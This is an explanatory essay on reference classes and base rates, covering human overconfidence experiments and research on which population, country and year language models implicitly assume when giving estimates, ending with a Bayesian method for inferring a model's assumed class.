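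In 1996 the behavioural scientist Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers should establish which base rate applies and what the person assumed before they use Bayes's theorem to mark such answers wrong. Suppose the description fits librarians ten times as often as farmers. If the man comes from a population with 20 farmers for every librarian, the probability that he is a librarian is about 33%, so "probably a librarian" is wrong. In a university town with only two farmers per librarian, the probability is about 83%, and the same answer is right.

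Experimenters can answer this objection by fixing the population, as Brenner and colleagues did. In their experiment, 206 Stanford students rated their personalities and answered 78 questions about their habits and preferred jobs. Another 39 students predicted the answers from short profiles such as "introvert, analytic, decisive". Half predicted the answers of one randomly chosen student with that profile, and the others estimated percentages for all such students. The two groups gave almost the same numbers. Overall, the predictors were 72.1% confident and 59.6% correct, so asking about a whole group didn't remove the overconfidence.

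Other students, who saw no profiles, estimated how common each answer was at their university. For the two profiles, these estimates correlated with the real answers at 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.48 and 0.55 for the predictions. The predictors could apparently have done better by ignoring the profiles and relying on what they knew about students in general. An ambiguous reference class can't explain this result. But when Brenner and colleagues repeated the experiment in Tel Aviv, the base-rate estimates did better for only one of the two profiles.

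The researchers chose the 78 questions to cover a wide range of behaviour, not at random, so their choice could partly explain the amount of overconfidence. The comparison between predictions and base-rate estimates is less open to this objection because both used the same questions about the same students. Such a comparison can give evidence of faulty judgement even when nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of questions. If people's confidence stays the same while their accuracy changes with the selection of questions, as in the comparison by Juslin and colleagues, the selection is a more likely cause of the apparent overconfidence than faulty judgement.

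## Whether a model's number describes the world, its training text or an ideal

The Stanford students who estimated how common a habit was at their university were describing real people, even when they got the figure wrong. A language model's number may not describe anyone, because models are trained to predict text and to give answers that graders rate highly, and neither is the same as measuring how often something happens. A model's figure for smoking could track the share of people who smoke, how often texts mention smokers, or how normal or acceptable people consider smoking. Asking which adults the figure refers to makes sense only if it tracks the share who smoke.

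### Describing text, describing events and guessing well

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that researchers often confuse three uses of a model's probabilities. A model can match how often statements appear in its training text, report how often events happen in the world, or give the single answer most likely to be right.

Suppose that 9.1% of adults smoke, but writers rarely mention that someone doesn't. Perhaps 60% of the sentences that mention whether a person smokes describe a smoker. The right probability of "smoker" then depends on the task.

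| Task | Probability of "smoker" |
|---|---|
| Continue a text as its writer might have | 60% |
| Report how common smoking is | 9.1% |
| Guess whether an unknown adult smokes | 0% |

The zero is correct for guessing because "no" is always the better guess, and it is right 90.9% of the time. If the model instead said yes at random in a share *p* = 0.091 of cases, to match the real rate, it would be right less often:

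$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.091^2+0.909^2\approx 0.835.$$

So someone who counted a good guesser's answers would conclude that nobody smokes.

Frequencies in training text can differ from frequencies in the world. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. They also cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, who found that models favour heads even when they are told the coin is fair, because "heads" is more common in the training text.

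Pretraining, the text-prediction stage, brings a model's probabilities close to the frequencies in its training text. Later training rewards good answers, and the reward is highest when the model always gives the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so the final probabilities are a compromise and needn't match the frequencies in the text or in the world.

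Users can avoid some of this by asking the model to state the percentage, as people do when they ask how many adults smoke. Wagner and Abend think this can give unbiased figures if the model is good enough. But nothing forces the figures to be consistent, so the probabilities a model states for several alternatives may not add up to 100%. The two also point out that choosing which percentage to state is itself a kind of prediction.

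The difference between describing the world and describing the training text matters when texts disagree. Suppose that the relevant texts give different smoking rates because they were written in different years: 40% of them give 20%, 35% give 15%, and the rest give 9%. A model that gives the most common figure will answer 20%, and one that averages the figures will answer 15.5%. Neither method involves choosing a year, although the 20% answer would look like the rate for a chosen year.

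### Diseases in text and in the population

To test whether a model follows its training text or the world, researchers need a subject on which they can measure both. In *Cross-Care* (2024), Shan Chen, Jack Gallifant and colleagues chose diseases. They counted how often training text mentioned diseases together with demographic groups, measured how strongly models associated the same diseases and groups, and compared both measures with real prevalence in the United States. The models' associations often differed substantially from real prevalence.

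Comparing a model's associations with its training text and with real-world rates can show which of the two the model reflects only when they differ. Suppose a disease is twice as common in men, but the texts mention it three times as often with women. A model that links the disease mainly to women then probably reflects the texts. If the texts also mentioned it more often with men, a model that linked it mainly to men could reflect either the texts or the actual prevalence.

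*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) made a similar comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so the study used datasets that developers commonly train on, which may differ from what GPT-4 learned from.

Counting mentions is also a crude way to measure how writers describe a disease's frequency in a group, because an article that denies a link between the two still mentions both. Using American prevalence as the benchmark causes another problem. Tuberculosis, for instance, affects different groups in the United States than it does worldwide, so a model whose associations matched patients worldwide would look biased in this comparison, and part of the gap would come from the difference in reference class.

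*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions can often describe a distribution accurately, but give nearly the same output each time they are asked to draw from it. The study attributes this failure to instruction training. A model that invents a hundred American adults, none of whom smokes, could therefore still give an accurate smoking rate when asked directly.

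People's tastes may contribute to this sameness. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers in which human raters consistently preferred the more familiar and typical ones. Training on such ratings teaches a model to give answers that are typical of text.

### The average, the ideal and the first number to mind

People's sense of what is normal mixes what is common with what is good. In a 2020 study by Adam Bear and colleagues, participants estimated that the average person watches 3.4 hours of television a day and put the ideal at 1.6. Participants asked for the first number that came to mind gave 2.9 on average, which lies between the two.

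Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 similar questions in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*. For each of 36 quantities, they asked in separate conversations for the average, the ideal and a first number. For 24 of the quantities, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. If both directions were equally likely, 24 or more would be on that side about 3.3% of the time (one-sided *p* = 0.033). Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction raises this to 6.5%.

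The answers themselves show a much bigger problem. This table gives six of the 36, each averaged over repeated runs.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories a person consumes in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 |
| Times a person checks their phone in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.60 |
| Percentage of adults in a city who smoke | 20.38 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Hours a person sleeps in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 |
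| Cups of coffee a person drinks in a day | 1.85 | 2.80 | 2.52 |
| Times a computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.80 |

The answer of 3.70 calories a day is neither a realistic intake nor anyone's ideal. It still counts as evidence of a shift toward the ideal of 2,000, because both numbers are below 2,400. The people in Bear's study gave a first number of 1,859.

Across the whole table, 25 of the 36 first numbers are between 2.4 and 4. GPT-4 seems to have had a default answer of about 3, perhaps because asking for the first number that comes to mind can be read as asking for any number.

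A default answer of 3 would produce the reported result even if ideals had no influence. Most of the quantities are bad things with averages well above 3, such as lies told or minutes of lateness, so a small number falls on the same side of the average as the ideal. A program that answered "3" to every question would be on that side for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4. The default also predicts the direction of GPT-4's shifts much better than the ideal does. GPT-4's first number is on the same side of the average as 3 in 34 cases, and on the same side as the ideal in 24.

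The six quantities with an ideal above the average support the same conclusion. GPT-4's first number moved up for only two of them, coffee and laundry, whose averages were both about 2. For sleep, exercise, fruit and vegetables, and carbohydrates, it moved down, away from the ideal and toward 3.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also ran a version with 40 quantities at temperature zero, where the software picks the most probable token at each step. All 40 first numbers were between 2 and 4, and 30 were exactly 3. This is stronger evidence for the default than for the researchers' result, although they took it as confirmation.

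They also found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the sizes of GPT-4's shifts and those of the people in Bear's study, and inferred that the model's ideals differ from human ones. GPT-4 did give stricter ideals. It gave zero as the ideal for 19 quantities, while the human participants did so for one. But if GPT-4's first numbers were mostly a default, their distance from the average is weak evidence of its ideals.

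### A larger test with new wording

In April 2025 Sivaprasad and colleagues released a revised paper, and a version appeared at a conference that July as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. The revision keeps the old table, with its 3.70 calories, uncorrected. It adds a larger experiment that covers 500 quantities and asks an ordinary question, such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?", instead of requesting a first number.

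The prompts failed for 10 quantities, and GPT-4 gave the same average and ideal for another 46. Of the remaining 444, the answer was on the ideal side of the average for 304, or 68%. Chance can't plausibly explain a split this uneven. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models before and after instruction training.

| Model | Ideal side, pretrained only | Ideal side, after instruction training |
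|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The share rose by 3 to 11 points with instruction training in all five models, but most of the pattern was present before that training. The researchers conclude that the pattern seems to start in pretraining, though their project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), still lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

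A simpler explanation is that the two questions call for different statistics. "The average number of parking tickets a person receives in a year" is a mean, but "the number of parking tickets a person receives" could just as well be the number a typical person receives, which is zero. Zero is below the mean and is also the ideal. Many of the 500 quantities are like this, because a few people do a lot of something undesirable and most people do little. A larger model may be more accurate about what is typical, so this could also explain the increase with size.

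Quantities with a high ideal could distinguish between the explanations. For example, a few people read a great many books, so the typical reader is below the mean, but the ideal is above it. People in Bear's study put the average at 7.2 books a year and the ideal at 17.4, and the first number that came to mind was 8.5, which looks like a pull toward the ideal. If a model's answers for such quantities were also above its estimate of the average, neither a small default number nor a typical person would explain them.

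### An invented hobby

The best evidence for a shift toward the ideal comes from an experiment in which Sivaprasad and colleagues chose the statistics themselves. They told GPT-4 about a made-up hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. They gave each person a grade from A+ to D−. In one condition more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a third the best grades went to people near the mean.

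When the researchers asked for the average, GPT-4 answered about 45 in every condition. When they asked it to pick a sample number of hours, the answers averaged 46.7 if more was better, 36.5 if less was better and 45.0 if the middle was best. A default of 3 can't produce these numbers. A difference between the mean and the typical person can't produce them either, because the two are the same on a bell curve.

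The effect was larger downward (8.5 hours) than upward (less than two). It also varied between models. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, gave 54.2 when more was better and 46.9 when less was better. The second figure is slightly above its own average of 45.2, so it shifted away from the ideal, and the researchers mark this result as statistically significant.

Besides grades, the full prompts also contained health advice. One said that doctors advised people to glub as much as possible, and another warned of serious health risks. Someone asked to pick a number after reading such advice might reasonably pick a healthy one. But the advice can't fully explain GPT-4's answers, which still averaged 42.9 and 47.8 in the two conditions when the prompt told it to make sure that the sample followed the distribution.

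Grades and medical advice affected the number that GPT-4 picked, but not the average it reported. The unchanged average may be the most important result for estimates of base rates, because "What percentage of adults smoke?" is closer to a request for an average. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4 lowers its estimate of the smoking rate because smoking is bad. The risk of such a bias is greater when a user asks for one example, or has a model invent a population of patients and then counts them.

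A medical experiment by the same researchers shows how such a request might arise. GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated how many weeks patients with various symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from the average it gave separately in the direction of the ideal, which was usually shorter than the average. But many of the gaps are tiny. For a patient with tremors and stiffness, the average was 12.5 weeks, the ideal 12 and the estimate 12.1. Some of the apparent optimism could come from rounding, because in 27 of the 34 rows that the paper prints, the average ends in exactly .5, as it would if GPT-4 had taken the midpoint of a range such as "12 to 13 weeks".

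### Reasoning models

GPT-4 answered these questions directly, whereas many newer models write out their reasoning first. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The researchers collected 210 pairs of statements, such as "There was an accident on the highway" and "Traffic was worse than usual", and asked both people and the models how likely the second was given the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people rated each pair, and each model rated it 30 times.

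The models' ratings matched people's fairly well for conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, even for pairs where the median human rating was there, and their answers to the same question almost never varied as much as people's did. The study included no questions about ideals, so it can't show whether these models shift toward them. It also can't show whether the models' ratings or the human ones were accurate, because nobody measured how often accidents make traffic worse. But it shows that reasoning before answering doesn't make a model's repeated answers resemble the spread of opinion among people. A model answering "20%" thirty times in a row therefore isn't evidence that the figure is well established.

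### When no class fits

Some numbers have no reference class. The clearest case is a default, which is unrelated to the question. A blend, like the 15.5% averaged from reports for three different years, depends on the question but isn't the rate for any of those years.

A remembered headline is harder to classify. The World Health Organization calculated "one in five adults" for tobacco use worldwide, and a model that repeats the figure for that population is using it correctly. But the model may also repeat it in an answer about American cigarette smokers or a single city. If it gives 20% whichever adults the question mentions, the number no longer has a definite reference class, even though a researcher could trace it to a source. Rounding causes a milder version of the same problem. A model that rounds to the nearest five points will answer 20% for both American tobacco use in 2024 (18.8%)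 and worldwide tobacco use in 2024 (19.5%), so a reader can't tell from the answer which one it estimated.

When an answer has no reference class, its error can't be divided into estimation error and class mismatch, because there is no true value for the model's class to compare it with. A grader can still calculate how far the answer is from what the asker wanted, but a grader who searches for a class that fits the answer may find one by chance. At temperature zero, GPT-4's first number for the percentage of adults in a city who smoke was 3. That is close to the 3.4% of Americans aged 18 to 24 who smoked cigarettes in 2024, so a grader who saw only this answer might conclude that it described young adults. But GPT-4 also answered 3 for the hours a person sleeps in a night and for the dollars a person cheats on their taxes.

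## The country and the year that models assume

Other answers fit a recognisable class, and the country is often the easiest part to identify. A chatbot that mentions the IRS when explaining income tax is describing the American system, even if it never names the United States. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) cite a report about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice because it applied American tax rules to Canadians. Wang and Suresh then tested which country's rules chatbots use when the user doesn't name a country.

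### Sixty prompts that name no country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They left out the names of countries, agencies and statutes, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching versions in English and Chinese. They gave every prompt to four American and three Chinese models three times, once with no added instructions, once with instructions to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers.

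A bilingual annotator read all the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and recorded the country whose rules or institutions each answer used. Some answers covered several countries without focusing on one, and others described only general principles. This table combines the answers from all seven models.

| Prompt language and instruction | US | China | Another country | Several countries | General principles |
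|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, be helpful | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, none | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, be helpful | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's home country. With no added instructions, the American models used Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts and American rules in 0.8%. The Chinese models used American rules in 16.1% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 7.8%. Under every condition, all seven models used American rules more often in answers to English prompts and Chinese rules more often in answers to Chinese prompts.

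Telling the models to give only one answer tripled the share of English answers that used American rules, mainly because the models stopped comparing countries. It hardly changed the share of Chinese answers that used China's rules, and most of the remaining Chinese answers were still general. Some of these may also have been about China, since a one-line answer about minimum wages may not mention a law or agency that would reveal the country.

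The forced answers are probably the closest comparison for numerical estimates. Someone who asks about minimum wages can get a general explanation, but someone who asks what percentage of adults smoke usually gets one number. The 74.5% figure isn't an estimate of how often chatbots normally assume the United States, because the share was about a quarter without the instruction to give only one answer.

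China may be a defensible guess for the Chinese prompts. Wang and Suresh wrote them in simplified characters, and most people who use those characters live in mainland China. English is a weaker clue because it is an official language in dozens of countries. But a guess that suits most users will still be wrong for some, such as a Chinese speaker in Germany asking about unemployment insurance there. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location or state at the start which country the answer covers.

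The audit covers only two languages, and its results depend mostly on one person's labels. A second coder relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 125 of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.78, which is good enough for differences as large as these.

The wording of the prompts is a bigger concern. They are noun phrases rather than real questions, and some of the Chinese versions may have included clues to the country. The prompt about administrative appeals, for example, contains the official name of a procedure in Chinese law. The companies that run the models may also add instructions that users can't see. Wang and Suresh therefore don't claim that language alone causes the difference, and they can't tell how much of it comes from the training text, from later training or from the companies' settings.

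### American answers in other languages

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in a wider range of languages, 12 in total. They asked 44 questions with short factual answers, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "What is the legal drinking age?" Annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 countries and regions where people speak those languages.

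Countries often share an answer, which makes it harder to tell which one a model has assumed. The drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right about Indonesia or may be assuming the United States. The researchers corrected for this with a simple subtraction:

$$B_{\text{US}}=P_{\text{observed}}-P_{\text{expected}}.$$

Here *P*<sub>observed</sub> is the share of a model's responses that include the American answer, and *P*<sub>expected</sub> is the share of correct local answers that happen to match the American one. Across the 11 languages other than English, *P*<sub>observed</sub> averaged 50% and *P*<sub>expected</sub> averaged 26%, a difference of 24 percentage points. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4. Models showed a larger difference after instruction training than after pretraining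 alone.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and Suresh, who found American rules in only 1% to 2.4% of answers to Chinese prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every response that included the American answer, even if it also gave the local one. In 17.5% of responses, the model added the American answer to a correct local one, and Wang and Suresh would have put many such responses under "several countries". The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses. So models often mention the United States without assuming that the user lives there.

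When several countries share a language, models tend to favour populous countries and Western ones. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than expected, and answers for Honduras and Bolivia less often. In English, the United States was overrepresented, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were underrepresented. Favouring large countries is reasonable for a model that has to guess, since a Spanish speaker is more likely to be Mexican than Honduran, but Hondurans will get the wrong answer more often.

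### The users whom a default answer suits

Many questions have no official answer that would reveal which country a model assumes, but its response can still suit some people better than others. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o answer questions without any information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. For each characteristic, such as age, income or cultural background, the study used up to 1,000 questions for which that characteristic mattered.

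Gemini's ratings were highest for people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. But Gemini may share some of GPT-4o's assumptions, so the researchers also asked people to rate the answers to 75 of the questions. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. The researchers say their conclusion needs stronger agreement than this. A good fit also doesn't prove that GPT-4o assumed a particular user, because a recipe that requires an oven suits households that own one, whatever the model assumed.

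Malaviya and colleagues also showed that the missing information can change how a grader compares two models. They had several models grade answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Without information about the user, the graders chose Gemini's answer for 53.0% of questions and GPT-4o's for 39.1%. When the researchers gave details about what the user needed to the graders, but not to the two models answering, the graders chose GPT-4o's answer for 53.7% of questions and Gemini's for 46.0%. Human graders hardly changed their preferences, so the reversal may depend on how model graders use such details.

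*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether models can use facts from long chat histories, but it also compared their answers with and without the user's country. Some questions, such as which mobile carriers are reliable, depended on the user's location. When models saw only the question, on average about 10% of their answers to these location-dependent questions fitted the country that the researchers had chosen for the user. When the researchers told them the country, 99.7% did.

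The 10% isn't a failure in itself, because nothing in the question indicated the country. But the models mostly gave answers for the United States or other Western countries, and seldom asked where the user lived or explained that the answer depended on it.

Models sometimes assumed a user was in the United States despite a hint in an earlier conversation that they weren't. One user had discussed the Dictionary of Canadian Biography and said they wanted to volunteer "here". When the user later asked for the best law school in the country, GPT-5.4-mini had access to that conversation but still suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

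### Which year's facts a model gives

An outdated answer often looks like a current one, so a model's assumption about the year is harder to spot. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) estimated the assumed year by comparing each answer with the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023. They used tables from Wikipedia to create 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers over that period. Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022.

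The comparison used the F1 score, which measures how many words two answers share. If the model's answer has *m* words, the correct answer has *n* and they have *s* in common, then

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

Identical answers score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0. From this the researchers derived three scores. The target-year score compares the model's answer with the correct answer for one chosen year, such as 2022. The best-year score is the highest F1 score that the answer gets for any year from 2000 to 2023. The last score also looks for the best year, but gives less credit to years further from the target. For a target year *j*, it is

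$$\max_{2000\le i\le 2023}\ \mathrm{F1}_i\times 0.8^{|i-j|},$$

where F1<sub>i</sub> is the answer's score for year *i*.

Suppose a model is asked who coaches a football team, and it names a coach who left in 2019. If the target year is 2022, the answer's target-year score is 0 and its best-year score is 1. Its score with the penalty for age is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the answer is three years out of date.

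The researchers also tried to make Llama 2 give answers for 2022. In one version, they added "as of year 2022" to each question and showed the model five examples with answers from that year. In another, they trained it further on 2022 answers to other questions, without mentioning the year. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100, for the largest version of Llama 2.

| Version of Llama 2 | Target year 2022 | Best year with penalty | Best year |
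|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Year stated in the prompt | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Further training on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |

The second row is good evidence of class mismatch. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so Llama 2 must already have learned many of the 2022 answers it failed to give at first. The original version was also given five examples, though not time-sensitive ones, so practice with the format is unlikely to explain the improvement. The further training had almost the same effect, even though the questions never mentioned a year.

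Stating the year solved only part of the problem. The score for 2022 was still about half the best-year score, so many answers matched other years better. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the best-year score gives each answer up to 24 chances to match. Llama 2's training data may also have included few texts about 2022, since people keep writing about a year long after it ends. When the researchers trained copies of the model to answer for different years, the copy trained for 2019 matched its own target year best.

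The peak at 2019 comes from an average over thousands of questions, so it doesn't mean that Llama 2 assumed 2019 every time it answered. A model that gave 2016 answers to some questions and 2021 answers to others could have the same peak. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers were scattered over many years.

Llama 2 is now an old model, and many newer ones can search the web or read the date in their instructions. The test also has few questions with numerical answers, because the researchers discarded 90% of questions with numerical or very frequent answers to stop models from scoring well by memorising common ones. Its results therefore provide little evidence about which year a model assumes when it estimates a smoking rate.

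### The year a model states and the year it implies

A model can state one year while the rest of its text fits another. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the two years separately in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* To find the stated year, they used ten prompts, such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year", and averaged the years in the model's responses.

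To find the implied year, they had the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and looked at the tense of the next verb. A model that treats a year as past should continue with "was" or "were", while one that treats it as present or future should continue with "is", "are" or "will". The implied current year is the first year *y* for which

$$P(\text{past tense}\mid y)<P(\text{present or future tense}\mid y).$$

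If the past tense is more likely for every year up to 2022 but not for 2023, the implied current year is 2023.

The year implied by a model's verb tense differed from the year its training data ended by only 0.85 years on average across 13 pretrained models. After instruction training, both the implied year and the year the model stated were within a year of the end of the instruction data.

The two measures gave different years when the researchers told a model that it was some other year. They took a small version of the open model OLMo 2, with 1 billion weights, and trained it further with an instruction that stated the year. They then tried 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses implied that year in only six cases, or 1.7%. When the instruction gave the year as 1988, the model stated 1988, but its verb tenses still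 implied 2022. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030.

Among the other models, the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 stated the new year every time, and its verb tenses implied the same year in 53.3% of cases. The 9-billion-weight version scored 100% and 1.1% on these two measures, and Google's largest Gemma 3 model scored 29.6% and 25.6%. The gap between 94.6% and 1.7% is therefore extreme, but no model did well on both.

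The researchers could also move each year separately by editing the small OLMo model's weights. When they edited the link between years and verb tenses, the implied year moved to within six years of the target in all eight tests, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year changed that year but not the implied one. So the model probably doesn't store one current year and use it for everything.

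The date a model attaches to a figure may not match the year the figure describes. Suppose a chatbot's instructions include today's date, and it writes, "As of 2026, about 15% of American adults smoke cigarettes." The date may come from the instructions, while the figure comes from text about 2015, when the rate was 15.1%. The stated reference class would then be wrong for the figure, which describes American adults in 2015.

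The experiment doesn't show that chatbots make this mistake, because it didn't test any such figures. A model could use verb tenses that fit an earlier year and still recall the latest smoking rate, or the reverse.

van Adrichem and colleagues did try two tests that involved facts, and neither gave a clear current year. In one, they replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models mostly continued in the past tense, even for events that took place after their training data ended. In the other, they asked for the most recent instance of a recurring event. A model that names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for example, seems to be answering for some time between 2018 and 2021. Recalling a smoking rate is more like these tasks than like choosing a verb tense, so the clearest results in the paper may be the least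 relevant to estimates.

### Evidence about numbers

Most of this evidence concerns rules, facts and grammar, not numerical estimates. Even the numbers in the study by Mor-Lan and colleagues are mostly set by rules or standards, such as drinking ages and mains voltages. A model that has learned two drinking ages, 18 and 21, is unlikely to answer 19.5, but it could easily give a smoking rate that falls between two it has learned.

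*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions, mostly about official population and health statistics, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models answered about 50% of the American questions correctly, 49% of the British ones and 20% of the Nigerian ones. The three best models scored between 66% and 79% for the two rich countries, but none scored above 29% for Nigeria.

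Every question named its country, so these results measure what models know rather than what they assume, but they still help in interpreting defaults. In the experiment by Okite and colleagues, naming the country made almost every answer fit the user's location, but the graders checked only for that fit, not whether the facts were right. If a Nigerian asks for a national statistic and names the country, the model should use the right country, but its estimate may still be far off.

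The results also suggest that models don't favour the United States simply because they are most accurate about it. They were about as accurate on British statistics as on American ones, yet Mor-Lan and colleagues found that American answers were over-represented in English. The two studies used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive. More likely explanations are that English text mentions the United States more often, or that later training rewards American answers.

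When Afolabi and colleagues asked in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's main languages, accuracy fell by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries, even though the questions still named the country. So if a question names no country and the model gives a different figure in Yorùbá than in English, the model might have switched to assuming Nigeria, or it might just have made a larger error.

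Another model, Claude Opus 5, graded the answers. It accepted rounded versions of the official answer but marked clearly different figures wrong, so the accuracy rates don't show how far off the wrong answers were. When the researchers extended the test to all 54 African countries, they used the same source for a given statistic in every country. This kept the comparison consistent, but official sources can disagree, so a model that gave a figure from another official survey could lose the point.

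*NaijaFacts* also cites WorldBench, an earlier test of models on the same World Bank statistics for different countries, which found large differences in accuracy. To study defaults, researchers would also need versions of such questions that don't name the country. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a benchmark with one set of questions that name the place and another set that leave it out and have it supplied separately. Each question in the second set also has a partner place with a different correct answer, to show whether the model's answer changes with the place. The benchmark's examples include which agency publishes the census and which grades count as primary school.

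Smoking rates would be harder to use in such a test because many of them are close together. GPT-4's average estimate of the share of people who smoke in an unnamed city was 20.38%, which is close to the American rates for both tobacco use in 2015 and cigarette smoking in 2005.

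## Inferring the class from a set of answers

A single answer, such as GPT-4's 20.38% for smoking, can't show which reference class the estimate is based on, if any, because it could fit any class if it was off by the right amount. Averaging a hundred answers to the same question reduces random variation but leaves any constant error in place.

Asking different questions helps more, because the same class then has to explain all of the answers. The method has four steps:

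1. List the candidate classes before looking at any answers, and choose questions whose answers should differ between them.
2. Ask each question without stating a class, several times, in separate conversations.
3. Ask the stated-class version of each question for every candidate, with the same wording and format otherwise.
4. Find the class whose stated-class answers come closest to the unstated ones over the whole set.

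### A probability for each class

Bayes's theorem can turn "closest" into a probability. Let *x*<sub>q</sub> be the model's average answer to question *q* when the question states no class, and let *m*<sub>q,c</sub> be its answer when the question states class *c*. After *n* questions, the probability that the model assumed *c* is

$$P(c\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(c)\prod_{q=1}^{n} f(x_q\mid m_{q,c})}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\prod_{q=1}^{n} f(x_q\mid m_{q,c'})}.$$

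Here *P*(*c*) is the prior probability of the class. The likelihood *f* is how probable the answer *x*<sub>q</sub> would be if the model's reference class were *c*. The denominator adds up the same product for every candidate class, so the probabilities sum to 1.

The candidate classes should include "none of these". Otherwise the probabilities of the named classes will sum to 1 even if they all fit badly, and the least bad one may look like a confident finding. A simple way to model "none of these" is to treat every answer from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

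The following example has three countries and five questions. All the numbers are invented.

| Percentage of people who | Country A stated | Country B stated | Country C stated | No country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Live alone | 28 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Have a degree | 36 | 30 | 44 | 38 |
| Own a dog | 40 | 33 | 30 | 35 |
| Own a bicycle | 45 | 52 | 50 | 42 |

Suppose that when a question names no class, the model's answer is normally distributed around the answer it gives when the matching class is named, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The likelihood of each class is then proportional to exp(−*d*²/50), where *d* is the gap between the two answers. For smoking, the gap is 0 for country C, 4 for A and 6 for B, which gives relative likelihoods of 1, 0.73 and 0.49.

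| Class | Prior | After the smoking question | After all five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 32% | 88% |
| Country B | 30% | 22% | 1% |
| Country C | 30% | 44% | 11% |
| None of these | 10% | 2% | Under 0.01% |

Country C matches the smoking answer exactly and is the most probable after one question, but Country A fits the other answers better overall. If the model had answered 3 to every question, as GPT-4 nearly did when asked for the first number that came to mind, the probability of "none of these" would have risen to almost 100%.

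The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Raising it from 5 points to 10 lowers the probability of A from 88% to 53%. Researchers can estimate a suitable value by rephrasing questions that state the class and measuring how much the answers change.

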